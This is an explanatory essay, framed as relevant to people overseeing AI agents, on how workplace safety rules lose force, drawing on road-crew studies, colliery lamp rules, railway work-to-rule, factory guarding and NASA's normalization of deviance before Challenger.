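# Why safety rules lose force with the people who apply them every day, and what this means for the oversight of AI tools

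## What it means for a safety rule to lose force

A safety rule is a written instruction that limits how people may do dangerous work, such as a requirement to clip on a harness, shut a valve first, or never enter a tank alone. It loses force when the people who apply it stop acting on it, or only go through the motions, while the rule officially remains in place. Sociologists, psychologists and engineers have studied how this happens for more than half a century, mostly in industry. The question now also concerns people who supervise AI agents. These AI systems carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running commands or changing files, often after a person has clicked to approve.

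*Catching them at it* (Iszatt-White, 2007) describes the road construction and maintenance division of a large infrastructure company in Britain. The company required electricians to work in pairs because it thought the previous contractor's practice of letting them work alone was unsafe. The second man was supposed to stand at the foot of the lift, where he could keep the public clear and watch his colleague in the raised basket. A health and safety adviser told Iszatt-White he suspected that the second man instead sat in the vehicle with the newspaper and occasionally called up to ask if the other was all right. If so, two men were present, as the rule required, but the second was not doing the job he was there to do. Iszatt-White also reports that experienced electricians thought the requirement unnecessary and routinely got round it.

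The same company supplied anti-vibration gloves to men who used pneumatic drills. Years of work with such tools can cause vibration white finger, a painful and disabling condition of the hands. Iszatt-White watched men drill without the gloves, and when she asked about the risk, she kept getting much the same answer, that they had done the job for twenty years without problems. Nearly everyone seemed to know somebody with the condition, but this made little difference to how they thought about their own hands.

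Iszatt-White gained access through a senior manager who sponsored the research, at a firm that regarded its emphasis on safety as a selling point. She interviewed managers and supervisors, attended safety training and meetings, watched crews at work, and talked to the men in mess rooms and vehicles. *Rationalizing Violation* (Busby and Iszatt-White, 2016), a later paper on the same setting, analysed 21 recorded interviews and 134 accounts of rule-breaking.

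Her limited access affects how far the findings can be trusted. On motorways and big construction sites a safety officer or supervisor always stayed with her, which kept the observation short and gave the men an obvious reason to follow the rules. She wore all the required protective equipment while trying not to look like a spy for management. The men called her a "young lady", though she was 45, and apologised for swearing. She also encouraged them to talk about rules they had broken, which probably revealed things that observation alone would have missed but may also have led them to exaggerate. The study is therefore useful for learning what kinds of things happened and how people explained them, but it gives no rates for the pairs rule or anything else.

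### Harm that experience does not show

Iszatt-White separates two kinds of risk in this work. The harm from an invisible risk comes late or may never come, so the men do not connect it with what they did. Her main examples are deafness and white finger. One construction manager said that you wear goggles once something has flown into your eye, but you do not find out what the jackhammer did to your hearing until you are deaf. An uncontrollable risk remains even when everybody follows the best available procedure. A site agent told her about a motorway lane closure that a crew had laid out exactly to the regulations. A driver had a heart attack, went through the cones and killed two people.

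These risks call for different habits. Cones and signs help against the runaway car, but the men also have to keep watching the road, which Iszatt-White calls heedfulness. Watching is useless against white finger, so the worker has to set his own judgement aside and trust a limit that somebody else worked out. Sometimes both risks are present at once and the precautions conflict, since ear defenders that protect a man's hearing also stop him hearing the lorry. Iszatt-White saw this when two men filled potholes on a bend in a busy road. One wore ear defenders and cut the surface with a power saw, while the other directed the traffic and grabbed his arm when a lorry needed to come past.

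In that scene, the second man's purpose was obvious without a rule. An electrician at the foot of a lift may wait years before he is needed. The general problem is that an operator, meaning anyone who must follow a safety rule while doing the work, judges the rule largely by what he has seen it do. If nothing happens whether he keeps it or drops it, the rule starts to look like superstition, something people keep up out of habit or fear, with no effect he can point to. The company also taught its rules in a fairly directive way, which did not help. Iszatt-White found that the men remembered the rules and forgot the reasons. Drawing on the anthropologist Robert Edgerton, Busby and Iszatt-White argue that rules managers impose with no room for reasons turn into taboos, which people detest.

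The operator who calls a rule superstition may be right. In *How employers can protect workers from hand-arm vibration*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, tells employers that gloves can keep hands warm but that they should not rely on them against vibration. A second HSE page, *Gloves and warm clothing*, adds that gloves sold as "anti-vibration" are not particularly effective and can even increase vibration at some frequencies. It is unclear how much of this the company knew, though Hewitt, an HSE researcher, notes that HSE had published technical guidance on such gloves in 2005. The men also had a practical objection. One explained at a safety meeting that the gloves stuck in the grip of a fixing gun, so he could not easily pull his hand out.

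So the men who left their gloves off had a fair case, but their usual reason was a bad one. The harm develops slowly, and a man whose hands had failed would be less likely to still be drilling when a researcher came to ask questions. The men also kept using vibrating tools past the legal daily exposure limit, although HSE does recommend limiting exposure time. Twenty years of drilling had given them the same evidence about both rules, so it could not show them that the glove rule was weak and the exposure limit was sound.

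### Errors, violations and their types

Leaving the gloves off was a violation, a deliberate departure from a written rule. An error, such as forgetting the harness or misreading a gauge, is unintended. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, the psychologist James Reason stresses that most violators intend to break the rule but not to cause the accident that occasionally follows. A reminder or a clearer gauge may prevent an error, but it will do little to stop somebody who remembers the rule and has decided not to follow it. Reason also points out that a violation need not hurt anyone by itself, and that deaths often result from an error someone makes while breaking the rule.

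Some people in the field dislike the word "violation". Sidney Dekker, an Australian-based professor quoted in Drilling Contractor (2020), objects that it already puts the worker in the wrong and the rule in the right. His objection reflects a disagreement that Hale and Borys describe in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, between seeing rules as fixed limits set from above and seeing them as something experts adapt on the spot. The word is still useful for saying that a person knew the rule and departed from it, as long as it leaves open who was right.

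Iszatt-White takes her types of violation from a scheme that Rebecca Lawton, a psychologist, published in 1998:

- Routine violations are shortcuts that people take regularly, until the shortcut is simply how the group works.
- Situational violations keep the job moving when conditions make the rule hard or impossible to follow, for instance because the proper equipment is missing.
- Exceptional violations are unusual responses to unusual circumstances.

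Lawton also has a heading for "erroneous" violations, which come from lack of understanding or experience and sit close to the border with error.

Reason gives an example of each type. His routine example is the muddy tracks that walkers make across the grass of a park when the paths take a longer route. His situational example is from British Rail, whose rule book forbade shunters to stay between wagons while an engine pushed the wagons together. Some couplings were too short to fasten unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only at the moment of contact. So shunters stayed in between, and some died there every year. His exceptional example is a pipeline inspector who sees a colleague collapse from gas in a pit. The inspector knows from his training that he should radio for help and stay out, but he jumps in.

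A situational violation can turn into a routine one. According to Reason, people first break the rule because they see no other way to do the job, then notice that the forbidden way is easier and make it a habit. A rule can lose force across a whole group this way, whereas a single desperate act in a gas-filled pit barely changes anyone's belief in the rule.

Workers often depart from written procedures even when the work goes well. Ashraf, Peres and Sasangohar (2026), in *Towards a Worker-Centered Framework for Categorizing Procedural Adaptations*, fixed cameras to the hard hats of 14 operators at an American petrochemical company and compared 1,422 steps with the written procedures. The operators completed every task successfully but departed from the text in 32.9% of the steps. The researchers call these departures "adaptations". Many look harmless; the most common kind was a change in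 the order of steps, and some were extra checks that no procedure required. Workers tended to explain the habitual ones by saying that this was just how they did it. The 32.9% figure comes from one type of job at one company, and the operators knew that a camera was running. Completing 40 procedures without a mishap is also very weak evidence about an accident that might happen once in ten thousand procedures.

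Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause either. *When Good Workers Ignore the Rules*, a study from Alberta, found that workers with very high safety motivation still often broke procedures on purpose. In *Bending the rules*, a study of North Sea operations, Hudson, Lawton and colleagues (1998) looked for the cause in the procedures. They linked routine violations to poor procedures, situational violations to poor coverage of special situations, and exceptional violations to no coverage at all. They also report that people's opinions of a procedure were a poor guide to its quality, which makes it hard to settle the matter by asking the workforce.

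### Surface compliance and the blind eye

A rule can lose force without anybody openly breaking it. At one depot, a sign by the security check point told drivers to put on their seat belts. Iszatt-White saw drivers move as if to fasten their belts as they approached the exit, then leave them undone. Men who used vibrating tools estimated their exposure times when they filled them in at the end of the day, which let them finish jobs that the exposure limit would have cut short. Both are examples of surface compliance, in which a person uses a gesture, tick or signature to show that he followed a rule but doesn't do what the rule is meant to ensure. Iszatt-White calls such acts "gambits of compliance", a phrase borrowed from the sociologist Egon Bittner.

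The timesheets could go on like this only because managers let them. Iszatt-White saw managers ignore the breaches, because strict enforcement would have meant rescheduling the unfinished work or reorganising the gangs' rosters. One working foreman developed white finger while bringing a late tree-clearing contract back on target. Nobody told him to exceed his hours on the chainsaw, but they did tell him that he was doing well and catching up. He was the only chainsaw operator on the site, and one man could not have done that much work within the limit. He knew the limit too, and said that he was not bitter.

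Other men concluded that the company cared about profit and that the rules existed to protect the company if somebody claimed compensation. A site agent complained that men out on the road now worried about whether their signs were clean and upright, and paid less attention to the traffic.

### The author, the daily enforcer and the inspector

Any rule of this kind involves three parties. The author writes the rule. At this company, head-office engineers did this, drawing up risk assessments and working methods in general terms. The daily enforcer, such as a site foreman, mine deputy or ward nurse, applies or checks the rule in ordinary work. The outside inspector comes from a regulator or a client, and both put considerable pressure on this company to manage its risks.

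Of the people who write, inspect and enforce a safety rule, the daily enforcer usually has the least authority but the most influence over whether anyone follows it. The rule's author does not see the work. The inspector sees it only during visits, when people change their behaviour. One of Busby and Iszatt-White's informants said that men put on their protective clothing if they knew someone was out doing a safety tour, and otherwise left it off. On all other days, the foreman decides whether the general rule fits a particular road and what happens to a man who ignores it. One supervisor said he had an off-the-record chat first and used the disciplinary route only for those who persisted. This is humane and probably sensible, but it means that the first breach goes unrecorded, so neither the author nor the inspector learns that the rule is failing.

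Reason, too, thinks that control over safe behaviour must belong to the work group. He wants first-line supervisors who know the job from experience and have both the men's respect and the management's backing. But a foreman is often an operator as well, with the same deadline as everyone else. The foreman with white finger told Iszatt-White about a man he had sent out with a chainsaw that day. He said that if the man went over his time, that was the man's own choice, and you could not physically force him to stop.

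Gill's (2025) review of 254 publications, *Rule Breaking in Organizations*, excludes violations of rules that nobody enforces, which the sociologist Alvin Gouldner had called "mock rules". Gill's definition of rule-breaking therefore does not cover violations of a rule that has lost its force completely. Gill also finds the field fragmented, with management scholars tending to explain rule-breaking by individual choice, and sociologists and criminologists by culture and socialisation.

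There are four competing explanations for why operators and daily enforcers stop applying a safety rule. The first is that the danger seems smaller to them each time someone skips the step and nothing goes wrong. The second is that the rule was poor to begin with, and the people who drop it understand the work better than its author did. The third is that the rule came from outside and they never accepted it as legitimate, so they only ever followed it for show. The fourth is that following the rule takes time and effort every day, while breaking it has no consequences because nobody checks or nobody acts on what they find.

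## The record from mines, railways and factories

Coal mining offers a well-documented case of a safety rule that people kept breaking although they knew its purpose. Coal seams release firedamp, a mostly methane gas that a candle can ignite. In May 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys. James recounts in *Safety Underground* (2015) that the disaster prompted a search for a scientific remedy. In 1815 the chemist Humphry Davy and the colliery engineer George Stephenson each produced a safety lamp, almost certainly independently.

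### Mines and the safety lamp

Davy surrounded the flame with fine wire gauze. Air and firedamp could pass in through the holes, but the metal carried away so much heat that the flame could not pass out. The lamps were dim, and figures from 1879 suggest that it took between four and five of them to match one standard candle. Miners therefore went on using candles where they could, opened their lamps, or damaged the gauze to get more light. Some also opened their lamps to light a pipe.

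The flame also went out easily. A miner then had to relight the lamp where he stood, possibly in gas, or walk back as much as three miles to have it relit (Murray and Silvestre, *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*). A miner paid only for the coal he dug could lose perhaps a tenth of his day's pay on one such walk. Better ventilation made this worse for a while. Mechanical fans cleared out the gas, but the early lamps needed still air to stay alight, and in 1868 nearly all the safety lamps in Britain were still variants of them. A strong draught could even drive the flame of a Davy lamp through the gauze, so obeying the rule did not guarantee a man's safety.

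The first rules about lamps are reputed to have been strict on paper and ignored underground, and outsiders' observations from around 1840 support this. Two accidents in Cumberland pits, in 1838 and 1839, began when someone did a safety check with a naked flame. The Royal Commission on Children's Employment later complained that it was absurd to carry a Davy lamp in one hand and a lit candle in the other. (The habit made a little more sense than the commissioners allowed, because a Davy flame burns higher and bluer in firedamp, which warns of the gas if someone looks at the lamp in time.) In 1844, after an explosion killed 95 at Haswell colliery in County Durham, the government sent the scientist Michael Faraday to assist the inquest. James reports that Faraday was appalled at the lax procedures and at one point found he was sitting on a bag of gunpowder while a naked candle was in use. These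 pits had all had recent accidents, so they may make the average pit look worse than it was. We also learn little from them about how often managers punished anyone.

In 1855 Parliament tightened the system by requiring every colliery to observe seven general rules, none of which dealt with lamps. Owners also had to draw up special rules for their own pits, which *Accidents in Mines* explains were as binding as the Act itself once the Home Secretary had approved them. The Northern Mine Research Society's *General Rules of the Colliery from the Mines Inspectors Report 1855* reproduces the code for Lancashire, Cheshire and North Wales. Under rule 6, a collier who had orders to use a safety lamp had to provide it himself and hand it to a lampman for checking before he started. If it went out, he could not open it and had to go to the bottom of the shaft or another appointed station, where an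 official would relight it or give him a fresh one. If oil or dust clogged the gauze, he had to stop using the lamp until it was clean. The rule did not compensate him for the coal he failed to dig during these interruptions. He could not smoke, carry matches or test for gas with a candle. If the lampman missed a fault, the collier could not use that as an excuse.

Several daily enforcers shared the work of applying this rule:

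- The hooker-on, who worked at the bottom of the shaft, had to examine the lamps when told to, lock them where required, and turn back anyone whose lamp was unsafe.
- The fireman went round before the shift with a safety lamp, looking for gas. Where he found it he put up a board with the word "FIRE" or blocked the entrance.
- The underlooker, who ran the work underground, had to ban naked lights near old workings and falls of roof. He also had orders to put life and limb first and to stop anything unusually risky until the manager gave directions.

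This seemingly thorough system left plenty to discretion. The fireman had to report a man who was "habitually careless" or who wilfully risked an explosion, so he could presumably let an occasional lapse go. The people who enforced the rules were also responsible for output. In the *Colliery Rules* from William Alexander's 1856 inspection report on western Scotland, the underground manager ran all the colliery's operations and also had to enforce the regulations. One supposed safety rule required colliers to work "continuously, industriously, and without unnecessary intermission". Another placed the whole risk of accidents during tunnel repairs on the roadsmen who did them. A third banned the "common but highly dangerous practice" of lighting the gas that escaped from a crack to see how much there was. Whoever drafted these rules knew what went on underground, and seems to have cared about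 output and blame as well as explosions.

### Miners in court

By the 1870s, lamp rules were enforced at least some of the time. The Sheffield Telegraph's *Breaches of Colliery Rules* describes the 1876 hearing of a collier from Denaby Main, in Yorkshire, charged with standing his lamp on its base instead of hanging it up. The prosecutor granted that this might look trivial. Ten years later, according to the Sheffield Independent's *Breach of Colliery Rules*, a 15-year-old boy from the same pit had to pay ten shillings for taking a tobacco pipe underground. In 1912 the company that owned the nearby Cadeby pit was still prosecuting its own men, and the Mexborough & Swinton Times' *Colliery Offences at the Cadeby Pit* reports a fine in every case.

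An 1891 case shows how several checks could fail together. *Breaches of Colliery Rules at Cortonwood*, in the Mexborough & Swinton Times, lists summonses against a miner for not making sure his lamp was locked, a lampman for not checking the lock when he handed a lamp out, and a deputy, an official with duties like the fireman's, for not examining the lamp. If the charges were sound, all three failed to make checks that were their duty. Each man may have relied on the other two, though the charges alone are not enough to establish that.

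The penalties did not fall evenly. According to Hansard, an MP asked the Home Secretary in July 1883 about two cases before the Whitehaven magistrates. In the first, the magistrates fined the owner and the manager of a colliery 25 shillings each for allowing naked lights after somebody had seen gas. Two men had died. In the second, two young miners each received a month's imprisonment with hard labour for unlocking a safety lamp. The MP took the facts of the first case from a local newspaper, but the minister did not dispute the sentences. He replied that the first charge was for carelessness, in a case where people disagreed about the danger, and the second was for a wilful act. This is close to the distinction between an error and a violation, but letting men work with naked lights after a report of gas does not look much like an error. A miner could reasonably have concluded that the courts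 treated his violations as more serious than his employer's.

Prosecutions did not end the problem either. Murray and Silvestre note that inspectors in Germany's Ruhr coalfield were still finding unsafe lights in gassy mines in 1887.

### The Mammoth explosion and the case against the miners

Many accounts of careless miners come from people who had some reason to blame them. On 27 January 1891 an explosion killed 109 people at the Mammoth mine in Pennsylvania. William Jenkins, the state inspector for the district, wrote in the Inspectors of Mines report for that year that nobody seemed accountable for these deaths. He thought most of the other 25 people killed in his district had died through their own recklessness or lack of forethought. He feared for miners' safety if they would not accept "a more rigid discipline" and report violations.

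That complaint was about another mine, the Yough slope, which Jenkins visited less than four weeks after the explosion. The fire boss there, Samuel Woods, had the same job as a British fireman. He had reported that morning that he had examined all the working places and that they were safe, but Jenkins found that he had not examined half of the mine where men were working. The miners he had endangered, who had worked under him for nineteen months, then passed a resolution supporting him and expressed sympathy that he had got caught up in "matters of small importance". Woods pleaded guilty, and the judge suspended his sentence on payment of costs. Jenkins had a strong case, because Woods's report was a very dangerous kind of surface compliance.

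His account of Mammoth deserves more suspicion. He had visited the mine eleven days before the explosion and reported it in fair condition, so he had an interest in finding that nobody could have known of the danger. He also praised the owner, the H. C. Frick Coke Company, and wrote that in forty years he had seen no better-equipped mines. Yet he mentions without criticism that on the day before the explosion the mine boss and the fire boss had walked with naked lights over the roof fall where the gas later built up. Many witnesses, however, testified that they had found no gas in the mine. British law made a similar allowance. The 1887 Act, as it appears in the Irish Statute Book, required a locked safety lamp for the inspection before each shift, except in mines where nobody had found inflammable gas in the previous twelve months.

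Blaming the workman could also save an employer money. Mark Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, explains that American courts usually refused damages if the employer could show that the injured man was partly at fault or had accepted the risk, or that a fellow employee had caused the injury. At Haswell, the letters appointing Faraday and a colleague already called the explosion an "accident", and James points out that a verdict of accident meant the owners would not have to compensate the families.

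Miners as a group did not oppose safety rules. The miners' union in Pennsylvania's anthracite region lobbied for a mine safety law in 1869 and a stronger one in 1870, according to *From the Molly Maguires to the United Mine Workers*. Rosner and Markowitz (2020), in *A Short History of Occupational Safety and Health in the United States*, argue that workers have always recognised the dangers of their work and fought over them. But a miner could support a stricter law and still skip a precaution when taking it would reduce his wages.

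Roof props are one example. Anthracite miners traditionally fetched their own props from a central pile on the surface, and few would "waste" time going up for another. One Pennsylvania inspector wanted the company to do the propping, another wanted extra pay for it, and a third wanted the company to deliver the timber to where the men were working. The legislature chose delivery in 1883. The book does not isolate the effect of this change, but it reports that accident rates in general kept rising despite the new laws. Delivery may not have been enough, because a man on piece rates still lost time setting the prop. Murray and Silvestre quote a British inspector who often found men in danger for lack of props that lay unused a few yards away.

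Aldrich also thinks that pay by the ton often led miners to put safety second, and that "miners themselves were by no means blameless". But he gives at least as much weight to the layout of American mines, where men worked in separate rooms and were hard for bosses to supervise. British mines kept the men closer together and needed less blasting. From 1900 to 1904, 3.53 of every thousand American bituminous miners died each year, against 1.28 in Britain.

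Electric lamps finally ended this quarrel. Manufacturers had first tried locks, some of which needed a special tool kept at the pithead, but miners were good at getting round them. Other lamps went out when opened, which comes close to an interlock, a device that physically prevents an action until a safe condition is met. Electric lamps arrived around 1900, and battery lamps on helmets in 1930. They were brighter and had no flame to relight, so miners no longer had their main reasons for opening a lamp. Flame lamps stayed in use for detecting gas. Miners who wanted to smoke could still bring matches, so that part of the old rule continued to depend on searches and self-restraint.

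### Railways and the work to rule

Railway companies collected their safety rules in rule books and relied on signalmen, guards and yard foremen to apply them. The main drawback of obeying the rules was the time it took. Railway workers used this in a protest called the "work to rule", in which staff follow every rule to the letter and the service slows down or stops. The protest could hardly work if staff did this on ordinary days, so it is good evidence that the timetable depended on routine violations and that managers tolerated them as long as the trains ran.

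The slowdown when railway workers work to rule is weaker evidence that the rules were bad. People in a dispute with their employer will choose the slowest reading of each rule, and a slower railway may still be safer. But when a company's timetable conflicts with its rule book, the person on the track has to decide which to follow, as the British Rail shunters did when they stayed between moving wagons.

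American railroads reduced a similar danger by changing the equipment. Their freight crews had gone between moving cars to couple them and ridden on the cars to work the brakes. Around 1887 George Westinghouse adapted his air brake to long freight trains, and at about the same time Ely Janney developed an automatic coupler. Aldrich notes that this equipment raised productivity as well as safety, so the railroads had begun to fit it before Congress made it compulsory in 1893. His figures for trainmen, in deaths per thousand workers a year, allow a rough comparison with Britain:

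| | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American trainmen, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| American trainmen, braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| American trainmen, all causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| British trainmen, coupling | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Coupling deaths fell by more than half in America and by about a fifth in Britain. Subtracting coupling and braking deaths from the all-causes row leaves about 3.5 American deaths per thousand from other causes in 1889, 2.8 in 1895 and 4.5 in 1901. If crews had simply become more careful, we might expect these deaths to have fallen over the whole period too. These figures cover only three separate years, and changes in traffic could have hidden an improvement in care. Still, the lasting gains came in the two tasks that the new equipment had changed.

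### Factories, guards and the price of an accident

In factories, the typical rule required a guard over moving machinery. In the United States, state legislatures wrote these rules, often at the urging of their own labour bureaus. The Massachusetts bureau called for a law and a system of factory inspection in 1870. Foremen had to apply the rules every day, and a guard that got in the way could cost a worker on piece rates part of his earnings. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Inspection, Enforcement, Compliance* attributes workers' tampering with guards to ignorance, resistance to change and, for those on piece rates, the wish to produce more.

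This can give a misleading picture of where the problem lay. Aldrich writes that American machines and power sources were still largely unguarded in 1900, so workers in many factories had no guards to remove. Massachusetts employers had a reputation for being conscientious, but the U.S. Department of Labor notes that even there the first investigations found "an appalling neglect of precaution", along with grumbling about "old maidish inspectors". Most states' factory commissions had too few staff and too little power to do much about the neglect.

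Inspectors can get used to violations too. The sociologist W. G. Carson argued that British factory inspectors came to treat employers' offences as an ordinary part of industrial life, a process he called conventionalization. An inspector who finds the same offence in most factories can hardly prosecute them all, so a warning may come to seem like the normal response. If Carson is right, a rule can lose force with the outside inspector as well as with the foreman, which gives workers even less reason to believe that anyone intends to enforce it.

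American employers changed their behaviour when accidents became expensive. Surveys from around 1900 found that families received compensation for only about half of workers killed on the job, and the average payment was about half a year's wages. In 1908 a federal law limited the defences that railroads could use against injured employees, and Aldrich estimates that the cost of a death to a railroad rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000. New York passed a workers' compensation law in 1910, and 44 states did so between 1911 and 1921. Under these laws an injured worker received a fixed payment without having to prove the employer negligent, so the company no longer gained by showing that he had been careless.

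Large firms responded quickly, in what became known as the Safety First movement. They guarded their machines, set up safety departments, required hard hats and safety glasses, and put workers on safety committees alongside managers. In 1913 companies founded the National Safety Council to share information. In the steel industry, deaths per million hours worked fell from 0.40 in 1910–1913 to 0.13 in 1937–1939, and injuries fell from 44.1 to 11.7. Across manufacturing, injury rates fell by about 38 percent between 1926 and 1939.

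The compensation laws account for only part of the improvement. Aldrich also points to lower labour turnover, which meant fewer inexperienced workers, and to factory electrification, which improved the lighting and made power transmission less dangerous. But small companies offer a useful comparison, because they paid essentially the same insurance premium whatever their accident record. He finds that the new laws had little effect on them, which supports the view that rules lapse when breaking them costs nothing, though the new cost fell on the employer. A machinist on piece rates had much the same reason to take off a guard in 1920 as in 1900, but his manager now had a reason to stop him.

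### Obedience or equipment

Today's workplaces are far safer than those of 1900, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from people obeying rules. In 1907, 2,534 people died in American bituminous coal mines, according to the CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999*. Aldrich puts the annual death rate in American mining at about 300 per 100,000 workers in 1900 and about nine when he wrote in 2001. He credits much of the improvement in work safety to higher accident costs, large firms' safety programmes and changes in technology. Deaths from mine explosions fell between the world wars because of technologies developed by the federal Bureau of Mines, which then did research and had no regulatory role. Aldrich's book *Safety First* does count careless work practices, along with new technology and weak employer liability, among the reasons American work had become so dangerous.

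New equipment did not always reduce deaths. In 1835 a parliamentary committee reported that the Davy lamp had led to more mine accidents, because it encouraged owners to work places previously too dangerous. But James finds that deaths per million tons of coal in north-east England fell steeply after 1815. Both could be right if owners used the lamp to dig much more coal in gassier seams. A lower death rate per ton also did not necessarily make each miner safer, since a miner's own risk depended on how many miners it took to dig the coal.

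Murray and Silvestre make the most direct case that better equipment made coal mines safer between 1850 and 1900. Over that period, the rate of fatal accidents fell by 50 to 75 percent in every country they studied except Prussia. The historian Oliver MacDonagh had earlier credited inspectors with reducing deaths from explosions. Murray and Silvestre reply that in Britain the overall death rate in mines had already fallen by more than half before effective inspection began in 1872, and that it rose in the first few years afterwards. Deaths from firedamp explosions then dropped to nearly zero in the 1890s, as better lamps, fans and explosives spread. Electric lamps, which ended the old quarrel with the miners, arrived too late to explain this drop.

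Murray and Silvestre also tested the idea statistically in France and Prussia by comparing death rates with the number of ventilation fans and with changes in the law. More fans went with fewer deaths from firedamp explosions. In Prussia, closer inspection after a change in the mining law in 1892 went with fewer deaths from falling roofs and walls, while the French results on regulation were mixed. The data are limited, and the German fan counts, for instance, cover only the Ruhr but stand in for all of Prussia. Still, it makes sense that fans would reduce explosions and inspection would reduce roof falls. Fans clear gas even if miners ignore the rules, but someone has to set the props that hold up a roof, and an inspector can easily see whether they have.

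So enforcement probably saved lives where safety depended on what each miner did at the coal face. Murray and Silvestre concede that miners may also have become less willing to relight their lamps on the spot, or more careful with explosive charges, but they had no French or German sources with which to check.

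## The view that safe outcomes teach people to disregard the rule

One explanation for why safety rules lose force is that people break them without coming to harm and learn to doubt the danger. A miner who opened his lamp underground for light or a smoke was usually unharmed, which gave him one more reason to think that the officials exaggerated the risk. A whole group can come to drop a rule in this way without anyone being lazy or stupid, and managers can learn the same lesson as their workers.

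### The arithmetic of a career

Suppose that breaking a certain rule causes an accident once in 10,000 shifts on average, and that a worker breaks it on every shift of his career, which is 5,000 shifts over about twenty years. If the shifts are independent, the chance that he retires without ever having caused an accident this way is (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000, or about 61%. But twenty such workers work 100,000 shifts in total, so their plant can expect ten accidents.

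| Whose experience | Shifts | Accidents to expect | Chance of no accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker after a year | 250 | 0.025 | 98% |
| One worker after a career | 5,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| Five workmates, careers combined | 25,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
| All twenty workers, careers combined | 100,000 | 10 | less than 0.01% |

A worker who calls this rule superstition is reporting his own experience correctly, and about twelve of the twenty could say the same. A manager who added up the accidents for the whole plant would reach the opposite conclusion. High staff turnover makes personal experience even more misleading. If a hundred people each work 1,000 of those shifts, there will still be ten accidents on average, but each person has a 90% chance of never causing one.

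Sharing the plant's figures might not fix this, since knowing somebody with white finger had done little to worry Iszatt-White's road workers. The plant may not have the right figures anyway. If the accident book records only that a man fell, and nobody counts how often people break the rule without falling, managers can't work out how often breaking it leads to a fall either. And as with the gloves and the exposure limit, a safe career does little to show whether the rule was needed.

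### How NASA got used to damaged seals

NASA had far better information than any single worker, because its engineers examined the hardware that came back from each flight and recorded what they found. They still came to accept a fault that later destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent nearly ten years studying how this happened.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned through the O-rings, the rubber-like seals in the joints of the solid rocket boosters. Engineers had been finding damage to these seals for years. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, they saw the first damaged ring after the second shuttle flight, and the cause was bubbles in the joint's putty, which could let hot gas through to the ring. They could not watch the seals during a flight, so, as Columbia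 Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains, they had to wait until the shuttle returned, work out what had gone wrong, and try to fix it.

The order in which the evidence arrived then misled the engineers, as Vaughan explains in *System Effects*. After a flight with damage, the next one often came back with less damage or none, so they believed they had understood the cause and fixed it. Sometimes the damage exceeded what they had previously considered acceptable, but the circumstances looked so unusual that they did not expect them to recur. Eventually damage became so common that they took it as a sign the boosters were working as predicted.

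NASA also made each of these judgements official. Before every launch, the engineers' assessment went through the Flight Readiness Review, a four-level process in which other specialists were supposed to challenge it. But the people at the higher levels depended on the project engineers for their data and analysis, so they approved the conclusion that it was safe to fly. That approval became part of the basis for the next assessment. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance, in which a group gradually accepts what it once treated as a warning sign.

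NASA stopped flying when it found a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, so its handling of the seals did not require a general indifference to safety. The seals were a more ambiguous problem, on a vehicle that had faults in many parts on every mission. The schedule and budget also left little time or money to study thoroughly a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F because the cold might affect the seals. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at lift-off was 36°F. Columbia Magazine notes that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA that the launch was unsafe. They were also arguing against a record of 24 launches without a disaster. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed,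 because even if every launch had a one in 25 chance of disaster, there would be a 38% chance of 24 safe ones in a row. The physicist Richard Feynman made much the same point in an appendix to the official inquiry's report, where he compared relying on past successes to playing Russian roulette.

### What the popular version gets wrong

People usually explain the Challenger disaster by saying that managers under pressure had broken the safety rules before without harm. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster gave some support to this explanation, finding that NASA had taken growing risks, apparently "because they got away with it the last time". Flight Safety Australia introduces the normalization of deviance with a driver who reads a message on his phone, comes to no harm, and makes a habit of it.

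In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she chose Challenger as an example of organisational misconduct, relying on the commission's list of broken rules. In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked the three most controversial items on that list against NASA's own procedures and found that the actions she had taken for violations fully complied with the rules. She abandoned her hypothesis, went back to the beginning of the booster programme, and eventually concluded that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct".

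The driver with the phone knowingly breaks the rule, but the law does not change. NASA's engineers and managers largely followed their procedures, and in doing so raised the amount of damage that counted as acceptable. Following the rules even made them more confident, because they believed it meant they had done everything possible for safety. An inspector who checked only whether they complied would therefore have found little wrong.

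Challenger is an imperfect comparison for the electricians who got round the pairs rule, because NASA revised its standard in meetings and on paper, while the electricians ignored a rule that nobody had revised. In both cases, though, people treated a safe outcome as evidence that the precaution was stricter than necessary.

Vaughan's evidence about what people believed is unusually good. She had access to over 122,000 pages of NASA documents and to transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. The interviewees had an obvious interest in saying that they had followed the rules, but she could compare their accounts with documents from before the accident. Even so, an engineer's signature on a risk assessment shows what he was prepared to approve, and he may have had doubts that he never wrote down.

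The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 appears to support this view. A piece of insulating foam struck its wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. Foam had been coming loose for years on flights that returned safely. A few days after the accident, the programme manager held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it." The official investigation found the same pattern as in the Challenger case, but this is not independent support for Vaughan's theory, because she says in *NASA Revisited* that she worked for the investigation and wrote a chapter of its report. The history of earlier foam strikes is better evidence because it does not depend on her interpretation.

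### Pressure towards the limit

A safe outcome may remove a reason to keep a rule, but people usually need a further reason to break it. Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) gives one. It describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, costs are so high that the company fails; beyond the second, the workload is too heavy for people to cope; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe.

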